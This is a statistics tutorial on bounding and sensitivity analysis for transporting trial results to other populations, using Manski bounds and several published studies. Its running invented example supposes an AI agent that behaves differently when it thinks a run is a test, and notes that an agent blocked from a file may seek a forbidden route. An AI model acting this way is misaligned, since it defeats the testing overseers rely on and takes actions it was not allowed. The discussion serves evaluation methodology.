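# Sensitivity analysis and bounds for treatment effects carried from a trial to another population

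## What must hold for a trial's result to apply elsewhere

A randomized trial assigns a treatment by chance and compares outcomes with and without it. The result describes the people, sites or systems that took part, but whoever acts on it usually cares about others, such as the patients a clinic will treat next year or the customers who will get a product after its release. Carrying an effect estimate over to such a population is known as generalization, transportability or external validity, and statisticians have developed methods for it.

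Some methods adjust the trial's result to the make-up of the new population, using characteristics recorded in both the trial and that population. Sensitivity analysis and bounds deal with unrecorded differences. Instead of a single number, they give the range of effects that are possible in the new population if the unrecorded differences are no larger than a stated size.

Trial participants often differ from the populations the results are meant for. *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations* notes that several trials of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group had few patients over 40 and few African-American and Hispanic women, relative to national populations living with HIV. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, give an example from software in which a company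 tests a new feature on power users who opted into a beta program, then releases it to everyone.

### Potential outcomes and the average effect

Each unit, such as a patient, has two *potential outcomes*, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect of the treatment on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The statistical solution is to estimate the *average effect* instead, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over a population. Treated units provide information about the average of Y(1), and untreated units about the average of Y(0).

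An average treatment effect is specific to a population. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with 20 members of Zeus's family and a heart transplant. Ten would die if all received the transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. But six of the ten women would die with it and four without it, while four of the ten men would die with it and six without it. In a family with three women to every man and the same risks for each sex, the transplant would raise the death rate by 10 percentage points.

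Sex is an *effect modifier* here, a characteristic that the size of the treatment effect depends on. If an effect modifier is more common in one population than in another, the average effect can differ between them even when the treatment has the same effect on identical units in both.

### A running example

In this invented example, a firm wants to know whether a safeguard stops its software agent from taking unauthorized actions. It randomizes 2,000 test runs, 1,000 with the safeguard and 1,000 without, and records whether the agent took an unauthorized action in each. This experiment is the *trial*. The firm wants to apply the result to deployment, which is the *target*. Tasks are either short or long, and deployment has far more long ones.

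| | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Effect | Share of trial | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 15% | 5% | −0.10 | 80% | 40% |
| Long tasks | 40% | 20% | −0.20 | 20% | 60% |

Over the whole trial, the rate of unauthorized actions is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20% without the safeguard and 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8% with it. The trial effect is therefore −0.12, or 12 fewer unauthorized actions per hundred runs.

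Task length modifies this effect, and the direction depends on the scale. The safeguard lowers the rate of unauthorized actions by more percentage points on long tasks than on short ones (20 against 10), but by a smaller proportion (half against two thirds). An effect can also be modified on one scale and not on the other. Hernán and Robins give the example of a risk that rises from 0.8 to 0.9 in one group and from 0.1 to 0.2 in another, where the differences are equal but the ratios are not.

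### The transport assumption and overlap

Write S = 1 for the trial and S = 0 for the target, A for the treatment a unit actually received, and X for the measured covariates (here just task length). The firm wants E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = 0], the average effect among deployment runs. It knows the mix of tasks in deployment but has no outcomes from there. What connects the two settings is the *transport assumption*:

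E[Y(a) | X = x, S = 1] = E[Y(a) | X = x, S = 0], for a = 0 and a = 1 and every x found in the target.

This condition means that, among units with the same measured covariates, average potential outcomes are the same in the trial and the target population. For the firm, long tasks in deployment would go wrong 40% of the time without the safeguard and 20% with it, as they did in testing. Short tasks would also go wrong at the same rates as in testing. The condition, or slightly stronger versions of it, is also called conditional exchangeability over trial participation, selection ignorability or outcome transportability. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, call it strong and untestable. The firm could check it only with outcomes from deployment, which it doesn't have.

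A weaker form asks only that average *effects* agree:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, S = 1] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, S = 0].

Suppose deployment makes every kind of run 5 points riskier, with or without the safeguard. The first form then fails, but the second holds. Dahabreh and colleagues show that this weaker form is enough to recover the average effect in the target, but not the average outcomes with and without the safeguard. The effect alone might be enough for a firm deciding whether the safeguard is worth its cost, but not for one that needs to know how many incidents to expect.

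The second requirement is *overlap*, which means that every kind of unit in the target also occurs in the trial. Formally, Pr[S = 1 | X = x] > 0 for every x in the target. If deployment included week-long tasks and the trial had none, any figure for those tasks would be extrapolation. Kinds of unit that occur only in the trial do no harm. Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identification strategies for combining an experimental study with external data*, point out that strict eligibility rules make violations likely when researchers apply a trial's result to a broader population. Dahabreh and colleagues advise that if a trial enrolled only patients under 85, the target should have the same limit.

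Unlike the transport assumption, overlap can be at least partly checked in the data. Measuring more covariates makes the transport assumption more plausible but overlap harder to satisfy, because it divides units into finer groups, some of which will be absent from the trial.

The treatment must also be the same in the trial and the target population. If the firm ships a cheaper version of the safeguard than the one it tested, the table above is for a different product.

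### Two ways to compute the transported estimate

If both assumptions hold, the average outcome in the target under treatment a is

Σ m(a, x) × Pr[X = x | S = 0], summed over every kind of unit x,

where m(a, x) is the mean outcome among trial units with A = a and X = x. Each kind of unit contributes its trial mean in proportion to its share of the target.

*Outcome modelling* applies this formula directly. For the firm, it gives 30% without the safeguard (0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 40%) and 14% with it (0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20%). The difference, −0.16, is the *transported estimate*, which is the trial effect adjusted to the target's mix of measured covariates. When there are many covariates, a regression replaces the table. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend fitting a separate regression in each arm, so that any covariate in the model can modify the effect.

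*Weighting* changes how much each run counts but not its outcome. Short tasks are 40% of deployment and 80% of the trial, so each short run gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Each long run gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The arm without the safeguard had 120 unauthorized actions in 800 short runs and 80 in 200 long runs. After weighting, it has 120 × 0.5 + 80 × 3 = 300 unauthorized actions in 800 × 0.5 + 200 × 3 = 1,000 runs, or 30%. The arm with the safeguard had 40 unauthorized actions on short tasks and 40 on long ones, which gives 140 in 1,000 after weighting, or 14%.

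When there are too many covariates to tabulate, analysts pool the trial and target records and fit a model for the probability that a record with given covariates comes from the trial. Each trial record's weight is the inverse of its odds of coming from the trial. If the firm pooled its 2,000 test runs with 2,000 deployment tasks, 1,600 of the 2,400 short tasks would come from the trial, giving odds of 2 to 1 and a weight of 0.5, as before. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* used such weights to make the participants of a trial in Zambia and South Africa resemble national survey populations. Its analysts adjusted for covariates that differed between trial and survey and that they expected to change the effect.

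The two methods agree exactly in the firm's case because there is one covariate with two values. In general they differ, and weighting can be very noisy. Dahabreh and colleagues simulated a trial of about 200 people within a cohort of 2,000, with strong selection on an effect modifier. The unadjusted trial effect missed the effect among non-participants by 0.77, while all the adjusted estimates came within 0.06 on average. But the variance was 0.08 for outcome modelling, 1.13 for weighting with weights rescaled to a fixed total, and 4.45 for weighting without the rescaling. Outcome modelling had an advantage because its model was correct in the simulation. In practice, Dahabreh and colleagues favor *doubly robust* estimators, which combine the two models and are right in large samples if either model is. These estimators had variances between 0.15 and 0.26 in the simulation.

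The same paper applies the methods to a trial of coronary surgery in which 780 of 2,099 eligible patients agreed to randomization. Among trial participants with complete records, ten-year mortality was 17.4% with surgery plus medical therapy and 20.4% with medical therapy alone, a difference of −3.0 percentage points. For the patients who had declined, the transported estimates ranged from −1.3 to −1.9 points. All the confidence intervals included zero. Participants and decliners were similar on the recorded covariates, so there was little difference to adjust for.

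### Why randomization does not help

Randomization addresses *confounding* inside the trial, which occurs when treated and untreated units differ in something that also affects the outcome. Because chance alone decided which test runs got the safeguard, both arms have the same share of long tasks and of everything else, recorded or not, apart from chance differences. Randomization does not connect the trial to the target.

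The transport assumption compares test runs with deployment runs, and runs were not randomly assigned to these two groups. Somebody chose the test tasks and built the test environment. So an unmeasured characteristic U can be perfectly balanced between the arms of the trial and still be much more common in the trial than in the target, even among units with the same X.

Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, give the example of a blood-pressure drug and a gene variant that affects how the body processes it. Suppose 15% of trial participants carry the variant and 25% of the target population does. The average response in the target will differ from that in the trial, even though the variant is not a confounder, since the trial randomized the drug. A characteristic makes the trial's estimated effect wrong for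 the target only if it both changes the effect and differs in frequency between the two populations.

For the firm, the unmeasured modifier is whether the agent takes the run for a test. Test environments contain cues that a customer's system lacks, such as dummy accounts and unusually tidy files, so the agent may take many trial runs for tests but few deployment runs. If the safeguard works mainly when the agent suspects a test, −0.16 overstates its benefit in deployment. If the agent instead behaves well in apparent tests with or without the safeguard, the safeguard has little to prevent in those runs, and its effect in deployment would be larger in magnitude than −0.16. The firm cannot distinguish these cases from its logs, which don't record whether the agent took the run for a test.

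Hernán and Robins count a variable as an effect modifier only if the treatment does not affect it. If the safeguard alerted the agent, that would be part of the safeguard's effect, so the example supposes that the cues come from the environment instead.

Medical trials face a similar problem with Hawthorne effects, which are changes in outcomes caused by being observed. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (2019) notes that these effects are hard to identify when a study randomizes only treatment. Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024), in *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, allow trial participation to change outcomes directly. They show that the usual formulas still recover the treatment effect under ordinary conditions if participation and treatment do not interact. In the firm's case, if a test setting lowers the risk by the same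 number of points with and without the safeguard, the effect of −0.16 still holds, but the 30% and 14% risks do not.

How reassuring that is depends on the treatment and on the scale used to measure its effect. Suppose deployment doubled every risk in the firm's table. The rates would be 60% and 28%. Their ratio would stay the same, but their difference would double to −0.32. For a safeguard against misbehavior, "no interaction" with the appearance of a test seems a strong assumption on either scale.

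### Why a larger trial does not help either

The firm's estimate also has *sampling error*, the uncertainty that shrinks as the sample grows. If the firm treats the deployment mix as known, a 95% confidence interval for the transported estimate runs from about −0.21 to −0.11. This is wider than the trial effect's interval (−0.15 to −0.09) because the transported estimate depends heavily on the 200 long runs in each arm. Four times as many runs would halve the width, but would not reduce any bias caused by the agent guessing that it is in a test.

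A simulation by Asiaee and colleagues separates the two problems. Each unit's treatment effect is 2 + U, where U is an unmeasured modifier. In the trial, U averages zero at every value of the measured covariates. In the target population it averages 0.25, so the true effect there is 2.25. Even perfect adjustment for the measured covariates gives 2.00. The simulation was run 200 times at each trial size to count how often an ordinary bootstrap confidence interval, which gauges sampling error by resampling the data many times, contained 2.25. It did so about 50% of the time with 200 trial participants and about 7% of the time with 5,000.

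The gap of 0.25 stays the same as the sample grows, but 25 times as much data makes the interval about a fifth as wide. The small trial's interval contained the true value half the time only because it was so wide.

Coverage is a harsh standard if the only question is whether the treatment raises the outcome. Although coverage was 7%, the estimate was off by about a ninth of the true effect and had the correct sign at every sample size. But the interval alone can't distinguish a gap of 0.25 from one of 2.5, which would put the sign in doubt as well. To say anything about the gap, an analyst must either assume a limit on its size, as the same paper does by capping how far outcome distributions may differ, or assume no limit and accept worst-case bounds.

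## Worst-case bounds and the assumptions that narrow them

An analyst who assumes no limit on the gap between trial and target can still ask which values of the target effect the data rule out. The economist Charles Manski has studied such questions since the late 1980s. Researchers usually make assumptions strong enough to produce a single number. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, Manski (1992) recommends first asking what they can learn from the data without such assumptions, and then how much more they would learn by adding each one.

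Each step gives an *identified set*, which contains every value of the effect that is compatible with the assumptions so far and with unlimited data of the kind collected. If the set is smaller than the range of logical possibilities but larger than a single point, economists call the effect *partially identified*. The limits of the set are *sharp bounds*, the narrowest that the data and assumptions allow.

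### What the data show on their own

The derivation starts from missing outcomes. Suppose that every outcome must lie between two numbers, K₀ and K₁, and that an analyst sees the outcomes of only part of a population. The population average is then

(average of observed outcomes × share observed) + (average of missing outcomes × share missing).

The only quantity the data don't provide is the average of the missing outcomes, which must lie between K₀ and K₁. Setting this average to K₀ gives the lower bound, and setting it to K₁ gives the upper bound. If 80% of people answer a yes-or-no question and half of those say yes, then between 40% and 60% of the whole population would say yes. The distance between the bounds is (K₁ − K₀) times the share of outcomes that are missing, so a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow them.

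Treatment effects pose the same problem, because we observe only one of each unit's two potential outcomes. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, revisits the 1990 bound based on this idea. If the members of a population chose their own treatment and a share p took it, Y(1) is missing for 1 − p of the population and Y(0) is missing for p. With outcomes between 0 and 1, the bounds on the average effect are therefore (1 − p) + p = 1 wide, whatever p is. Without data the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range.

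Worst-case bounds on the treatment effect always include zero, so they can't determine its sign. Each unit's missing outcome could be the same as its observed one, in which case the treatment had no effect on anyone.

Randomization solves the problem of the missing potential outcome inside a trial, but units outside the trial are missing both potential outcomes. The transport assumption is a version of survey statisticians' assumption that data are *missing at random*, which treats people who did not answer as if they resembled those who did.

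Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, points out that a trial covering a known fraction of the population of interest bounds the effect in the whole population, even if its result gives no information about anyone outside it. If trial units are a share q of the population, the population effect is q × the trial effect + (1 − q) × the effect among everyone else. For a yes-or-no outcome, the effect among everyone else could be anything from −1 to 1, so the bounds are 2(1 − q) wide. With the firm's trial effect of −0.12, the bounds exclude zero only if q exceeds about 89%. If q is 50% or less, the bounds include zero whatever the trial effect is.

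The firm is worse off than this, because none of its test runs is a deployment run. With q = 0, the bounds on the effect in deployment are −1 and 1, and the 2,000 test runs do nothing to narrow them. The data are consistent with the agent failing on every deployment run without the safeguard and on none with it, or the other way round. Nobody believes either extreme, but ruling them out takes information or an assumption about deployment.

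The calculation also requires outcomes with a minimum and a maximum. If the firm measured the money lost per run, a few enormous losses among the unseen runs could make the average arbitrarily large, and the bounds on it would be infinitely wide. Manski showed that the bounds on a median, by contrast, are finite whenever the analyst sees more than half of the outcomes. An analyst who picks a maximum loss to make the calculation possible has made an assumption, and the width of the bounds is proportional to the maximum chosen.

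### Known outcomes without the treatment

Often the target already operates without the treatment, so its records contain outcomes for that condition. Suppose the firm's agent is already deployed without the safeguard and takes an unauthorized action in 25% of runs, so the average of Y(0) in deployment is 0.25. The rate with the safeguard could still be anything from 0% to 100%, so the effect lies in [−0.25, 0.75].

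This range is half as wide as before, and its lower limit is useful. The safeguard cannot prevent more failures than there are, so if it had to prevent at least 30 per hundred runs to be worth its cost, the firm could reject it on this evidence without a trial.

The firm can use the same record to test part of the transport assumption. After adjustment for task length, the trial results imply a failure rate of 30% without the safeguard, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 34%. The actual rate was 25%, just outside that interval, so the stronger form of the assumption, that average outcomes agree, is probably false. The weaker form, that only the effects agree, might still hold. If it does, the safeguard would lower the rate from 25% to 9%, but the firm cannot check that until it has deployed the safeguard somewhere.

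Gechter (2015), in *Generalizing Social Experiments*, builds bounds from this kind of comparison. Gechter compares outcomes in the original study and the new setting among people with the same characteristics and treatment status, and uses any difference to learn about unmeasured factors. Larger differences give wider bounds on the effect in the new setting. By this logic, the firm should be somewhat less sure of its trial after finding 25% instead of 30%, and much less sure if it had found 60%.

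### Assuming that the treatment never does harm

*Monotone treatment response* is the assumption that the treatment moves no unit's outcome in the wrong direction. For the firm, this means that the safeguard never causes an unauthorized action. The effect in deployment then cannot be above zero, and because the known failure rate is 25%, it lies in [−0.25, 0].

The upper limit of [−0.25, 0] comes from the firm's assumption that the safeguard does no harm, so the interval is not evidence for that claim. The interval also includes zero, so it does not show that the safeguard helps.

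The assumption that a treatment harms nobody fails if it harms even one patient. In Manski's example, a cancer patient receives either chemotherapy or a placebo, and an analyst might be willing to assume that chemotherapy never shortens life. But some patients die of the side effects. A safeguard can also do harm, because an agent blocked from the permitted route to a file may look for a forbidden one.

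The firm's trial cannot rule out that the safeguard causes some failures. On long tasks the failure rate fell from 40% to 20%, which is consistent with the safeguard preventing 20 failures per hundred runs and causing none, or preventing 40 and causing 20. A trial can show that monotone response is false if some group fails more often with the treatment than without it, but no trial can show that it is true. The firm's interval requires only the weaker assumption that the safeguard does not raise the *average* failure rate in deployment, which can hold even if it causes failures in some runs.

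### Limiting the difference between trial and target

Unlike the assumptions so far, *bounded variation* uses the trial's estimate. It allows average outcomes in the target to differ from the trial's by up to a stated amount. Manski and Pepper used assumptions of this kind to study how laws on carrying guns affect crime, and Chan (2016), in *Partially Identified Treatment Effects for Generalizability*, adapted them to trials whose participants are not a random sample.

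The firm assumes that each arm's failure rate in deployment lies within λ of the transported rate. The failure rate is then 30% ± λ without the safeguard and 14% ± λ with it. The effect is −0.16 ± 2λ, because the two errors may go in opposite directions. Setting λ = 0 gives the transported estimate. Under this assumption, the safeguard lowers the failure rate for any λ below 0.08, the *tipping point*. At λ = 0.08, the failure rate in deployment could be 22% both with and without the safeguard.

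This is conservative if the two rates tend to move together. If both shift by 5 points in the same direction, the effect is unchanged, yet the interval at λ = 0.05 is 0.20 wide. An analyst confident that the rates shift together could limit the difference in effects directly, but the firm has little reason for that confidence because its agent may recognize tests.

Knowing the deployment failure rate without the safeguard narrows the bounds here too, because only the rate with the safeguard is then uncertain. The effect becomes (0.14 ± λ) − 0.25, or −0.11 ± λ.

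| λ | Effect, deployment rate unknown | Effect, deployment rate without the safeguard known to be 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.26 to −0.06 | −0.16 to −0.06 |
| 0.08 | −0.32 to 0 | −0.19 to −0.03 |
| 0.11 | −0.38 to 0.06 | −0.22 to 0 |

The tipping point rises from 0.08 to 0.11, but the firm can no longer defend a λ below 0.05 for both arms because the rate without the safeguard differed from the prediction by 5 points.

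Other assumptions relate groups to one another rather than relating the target to the trial. In an example from Manski, data on three clinicians' patients give three bounds on the probability of survival under some treatment: [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If all three groups would have the same survival probability under that treatment, it must lie in all three intervals, and so in [0.5, 0.6]. The narrowest interval, [0.4, 0.7], does not affect this result. If the intervals had no value in common, the assumption would have to be false.

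### Bounds for Indiana's schools

Chan applied these ideas to a trial of a new assessment system in Indiana in 2009–10. Students in the treated schools took four diagnostic assessments during the year, and their teachers received online reports to guide their teaching. Of the state's 1,514 elementary and middle schools, 56 volunteered, and the trial randomly assigned 34 of them to the new system and 22 to continue as before. Chan's outcome is whether a school's fourth-grade result on the state test counted as a pass, and the population is the 1,029 schools with a fourth grade.

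The volunteers make up about 5% of that population. With no assumption about the rest, Chan's bounds on the effect in language arts are [−0.93, 0.96], nearly the full range of possible effects. As in the firm's case, the bounds shrink, here to [−0.89, 0.54], once the analyst uses the records of schools outside the trial, which were carrying on as usual.

That is wider than it needs to be. None of the outside schools was assigned to anything, and the state has test results for all of them. Chan nevertheless counts the outcome without the new system as known for only half of them, as if the other half had been randomly assigned to the new system. Chan's intervals imply that roughly 89% of schools passed language arts. If so, the new system could raise the pass rate among outside schools by at most about 11 points, because the rest were already passing, and the bounds for the population are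 closer to [−0.84, 0.11].

Chan then limits the difference between the volunteers and the rest. In language arts, λ = 0.3 gives [−0.31, 0.83]. In mathematics, λ = 0.1 gives [0.02, 0.40], and Chan concludes that the system appears to have a positive effect on mathematics. With λ = 0.6, the mathematics interval widens to [−0.93, 0.99].

Chan takes the larger values of λ (0.5 for language arts and 0.6 for mathematics) from the standardized difference in earlier test scores between the volunteers and the population. That difference is measured in standard deviations of a test score and, as Chan notes, can exceed 1, whereas λ is a difference between two pass rates and cannot. When 89% of schools pass, the standard deviation of the outcome is about 0.31, so a standardized difference of 0.5 would convert to about 16 percentage points, not the 50 implied by setting λ to 0.5. Even with this conversion,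 the analyst would be assuming that the schools differ no more on the outcome than they did on the earlier test.

Chan ties the smaller values to the variance of the outcome. Variance measures how much schools differ from one another, but it does not limit how far volunteers as a group differ from non-volunteers. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is also at most 0.25, so it cannot be the 0.3 that Chan uses for language arts. Chan says these choices are only starting points and do not validate the assumption. Manski and Pepper instead used earlier outcome data, which Chan thought hard to do for a one-year trial.

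The mathematics result has a more serious problem. The paper's accompanying code divides the number of passing schools in each arm by all 56 trial schools instead of by the 34 or 22 in that arm. Because the treated arm is larger, this inflates the estimated effect. If every school in both arms had passed, the true difference would be zero, but the code would give 34/56 − 22/56 = 0.21.

The published intervals appear to come from this code. One of Chan's subgroups contains one treated school and one control school, so the difference in pass rates there can only be −1, 0 or 1. Chan's mathematics interval for that subgroup is [0.30, 0.70], centered at 0.5. The mathematics interval for the whole population is centered at 0.21, although the paper's unadjusted estimate of the effect is 0.095.

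With 0.095 in the formula, λ = 0.1 gives about [−0.09, 0.28] for mathematics. This interval contains zero, and the sign of the effect is determined only if λ is below 0.05. In language arts, where the unadjusted estimate is 0.048, λ = 0.3 gives about [−0.52, 0.62] and the tipping point is about 0.025. The bounds with no assumption hardly change, because the trial schools have so little weight in them. So after the correction, the only interval that showed a benefit across the state no longer shows one. None of these figures allows for sampling error, which is considerable with 56 schools.

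Chan prefers monotone response to bounded variation for this trial, reasoning that the state designed the system to help and that earlier research suggests such assessments do no harm. The designers' good intentions are weak evidence that no school did worse under the system. Assuming monotone response, Chan reports two upper limits for language arts using the trial data alone, 0.02 and 0.97, and focuses on the smaller one to argue that large effects can be ruled out.

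The smaller figure shows how narrow the range could be at best, but it is not a bound. To get it, Chan sets the unknown pass rate of outside schools under the new system to zero. This cannot be right even on Chan's own assumptions, because most of these schools pass without the system, and monotone response means that they would also pass with it. A valid upper limit has to use the highest value this pass rate could take. That limit is 0.97 with only the trial data and about 0.11 with the test results of every outside school. Chan was therefore right that the effect in language arts cannot be large, but the reason is the high pass rate across the state, not monotone response.

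### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Statisticians have long complained that such bounds are too wide. In 1954 Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a worst-case analysis for surveys in which some people do not respond. By 1977, Manski recounts, Cochran no longer favored the idea because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls Manski's bounds on treatment effects often uninteresting in practice because they often include zero.

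Manski replies that narrower answers require stronger assumptions, which make them less credible. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility in a 2003 book: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." On this view, if believable assumptions leave a wide interval, researchers should accept that interval as the finding. In an *Acceptance speech* (2026) for a Frontiers Award, Manski argues that even large samples cannot make precise predictions credible when the data are poor and knowledge of the setting is weak, though partly informative bounds may be possible.

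Manski also complains that researchers who run experiments tend to offer a few verbal conjectures about other populations in their discussion sections without putting numbers on them. He calls relying on untenable assumptions to carry a result elsewhere "wishful extrapolation". A reader who applies the firm's trial result of −0.16 to deployment without comment is making an assumption, just like one who writes down λ = 0.05, but leaves it unstated, so others can't dispute it.

 

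The law ranks two assumptions only when one implies the other. A limit of λ = 0.10 is more credible than a limit of 0.05, because whoever accepts 0.05 must also accept 0.10. The law cannot rank the assumption that the safeguard never raises the failure rate against the assumption that deployment stays within 5 points of the trial, because neither implies the other. Manski states that the law does not prescribe how to assess degrees of credibility, so comparing these two assumptions takes knowledge of agents and safeguards.

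In practice, the width of the worst-case interval matters less than how it narrows as assumptions are added. In *Identification of Treatment Effects with Selective Participation in a Randomized Trial*, Kline and Tamer (2018) set out which assumptions yield a single number and which yield only bounds when trial participants select themselves. People who disagree about a treatment can go through such a list and find the first assumption they disagree on. Manski calls the conclusions they share up to that point a "domain of consensus".

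*Instrumental Variables* (2014) makes a different criticism that is harder to dismiss. It grants that Manski's approach is principled and coherent but objects to reporting the bounds alone, because two data sets can produce identical bounds even when one contains clear evidence of a benefit in some part of the population and the other contains no evidence of a benefit anywhere. It proposes reporting both the bounds and the estimate for the group where the data identify the effect. The firm's case is an extreme example, since its worst-case interval for deployment would be [−1, 1] whether the trial had found that the safeguard prevented every failure or none.

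## Allowing for one missing effect modifier

Bounded variation requires the analyst to choose λ, and it is hard to justify 0.05 over 0.10. An analyst who suspects a particular unmeasured effect modifier can instead describe the gap in treatment effect between trial and target with two quantities: how strongly the modifier changes the effect, and how much its average differs between the two populations. People who know the treatment or the target population often have some basis for judging each.

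### Strength times imbalance

We suppose that the transport assumption would hold if the analyst could adjust for the missing modifier, U, as well as X. In *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, Asiaee and colleagues derive the error from leaving U out.

They start by assuming that average outcomes follow a straight line in U. Among units with covariates x and modifier value u, the average of Y(a) is g(a, x) + h(a, x) × u, in the trial and the target alike. Subtracting the untreated average from the treated one gives the effect for such units:

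[g(1, x) − g(0, x)] + β(x) × u, where β(x) = h(1, x) − h(0, x).

β(x) is the *strength* of the modifier, the change in the effect for each unit of U. Averaging over U replaces u with its mean, which may differ between trial and target. The part in square brackets is the same in both settings and cancels when we subtract, so at each x

target effect − trial effect = β(x) × Δ(x), where Δ(x) = E[U | X = x, S = 0] − E[U | X = x, S = 1].

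Δ(x) is the *imbalance*. Averaging over the target's mix of covariates gives

target effect = transported estimate + average of β(X) × Δ(X) in the target.

The straight line is a restriction only when the modifier can take more than two values, as age and severity can. With a yes-or-no modifier there are only two points, and a line can always pass through both.

In the firm's case, U is whether the agent believes the run is a test. Suppose the safeguard prevents 20 more failures per hundred runs when the agent believes this than when it doesn't, so that β = −0.20. Suppose also that the agent's beliefs are as follows.

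| Share of runs taken for tests | Trial | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 85% | 35% |
| Long tasks | 60% | 10% |
| All tasks, each setting's own mix | 80% | 20% |
| All tasks, deployment's mix | 70% | 20% |

At both task lengths, such runs are 50 percentage points more common in the trial than in deployment, so Δ = −0.50 and the product is +0.10. Adding this to the trial effects gives a deployment effect of 0 on short tasks, compared with −0.10 in the trial, and −0.10 on long tasks, compared with −0.20. With 60% long tasks, the average effect in deployment is −0.06, whereas the unadjusted trial effects would give −0.16.

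The sign reverses only if the product of strength and imbalance exceeds 0.16. That would take an imbalance above 80 points at a strength of 0.20, or a strength above 0.32 at an imbalance of 50 points. The error can also make the effect more negative. If the safeguard does less in apparent tests, β is positive, and a strength of 0.20 with an imbalance of 50 points gives −0.26. An analyst who cannot tell the direction, but is willing to cap the strength at 0.20 and the imbalance at 50 points for every kind of run, gets the interval from −0.26 to −0.06.

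With a constant strength of 0.20, the trial effect on short tasks can average −0.10 only if it is −0.13 in the runs taken for tests and +0.07 in the rest, where the safeguard would cause failures. If the safeguard never raises the failure rate, the strength on short tasks can be at most about 0.12. With a strength of 0.12 on short tasks and 0.20 on long ones, the products are 0.06 and 0.10, and the effect in deployment is about −0.08.

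If several modifiers are missing, their products add up. Three products of 0.06 each would together reverse the sign, though none could do so alone.

### When the trial recorded the modifier

Sometimes the trial measured a modifier that the target's data lack. Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator*, point out that the analyst can then use the trial data to estimate how strongly the modifier changes the treatment effect, through a regression in which the modifier interacts with the treatment. Only the modifier's mean in the target remains unknown, so the analyst chooses a plausible range for it and computes the target's treatment effect at each end.

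If the firm's logs had recorded the agent's suspicions during testing, the firm could estimate the effect in deployment as −0.02 − 0.20p, where p is the share of deployment runs the agent takes for tests. This lies between −0.02 and −0.22, so no value of p reverses the sign. But the −0.02 would come from only about 200 runs in each arm, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so even with a good log, the firm could not tell whether the safeguard works on an agent that suspects nothing.

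Nguyen and colleagues apply the method to data from 200 participants in a trial of group counseling and nicotine patches for smokers in treatment for alcohol or drug use. The target population was US adults who had sought such treatment and smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, represented by 934 respondents to a 2014 national survey. In the trial, the program cut smoking by about ten cigarettes a day. The reduction was 4.09 cigarettes larger among African-American participants and 0.60 larger for each additional cigarette smoked daily at the start. It was 2.37 cigarettes smaller for each additional point on a five-point scale of addiction severity, which the survey did not measure.

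The survey population was 7.2% African-American and smoked 17.6 cigarettes a day on average. With a mean addiction score of v, the effect there is

−6.15 − 4.09 × 0.072 − 0.60 × 17.6 + 2.37 × v.

The mean addiction score in the trial was 4.05, and Nguyen and colleagues varied v from 3 to 5. The estimated effect is −9.87 cigarettes a day (95% confidence interval −12.51 to −7.23) at v = 3 and −5.13 (−7.98 to −2.28) at v = 5. The effect would reach zero only at a v of about 7.2, but the scale stops at 5, so not knowing the addiction score cannot overturn the finding that the program reduces smoking.

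The regression is a weaker part of the analysis. A stepwise search among many candidate interactions chose the three modifiers, and the confidence intervals do not account for that search. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the trial to resemble the survey before fitting the regression, the range became −8.36 to −4.83. The coefficient on addiction fell to 1.77, with a confidence interval from −1.77 to 5.30, so even the direction of the modification is uncertain.

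Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, used synthetic data modeled on a trial of a new HIV drug combination, with the gain in CD4 cells (a measure of immune health) as the outcome. The trial recorded severe immune suppression, which affected 46% of participants, but the target's data did not. As the assumed share in the target rose from 20% to 60%, the estimated gain rose from 36.2 to 39.3 cells without weighting and fell from 38.4 to 37.5 with weighting. The benefit was clear in both cases. The method treats only the modifier's share in the target as unknown, but trials usually have too few participants to study effect modification, so its strength is uncertain too. Nguyen and colleagues advise treating a doubtful modifier as a modifier, and they generally prefer the weighted version because it gives some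 protection against a wrong regression model. They also extend the method to risk ratios and odds ratios, since a straight-line model often fits yes-or-no outcomes poorly.

### When neither dataset has the modifier

If neither the trial nor the target data contain the modifier U, the analyst has to supply both its strength and its imbalance. For this case, the 2016 paper proposed multiplying the strength by the plain difference in the mean of U between the two samples. In 2018, Nguyen and colleagues corrected that result and concluded that their method does not extend to a modifier missing from the trial. Leaving U out of the regression distorts the coefficients of the recorded modifiers. Weighting does not need those coefficients, but the analyst then has to know the mean of U in the *weighted* trial, which is hard to judge intuitively.

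In the firm's table, the agent takes 80% of trial runs and 20% of deployment runs for tests, a difference of 60 points. Ten of those points arise because short tasks look more like tests and the trial had more of them, which the adjustment for task length already accounts for. Multiplying by 60 points instead of 50 would put the effect at −0.04 instead of −0.06. The identity is still correct, but the imbalance in it is the difference between trial and deployment units with the same X. Analysts should therefore ask an engineer how often the agent suspects a test on *long tasks* in each setting, and then on short ones.

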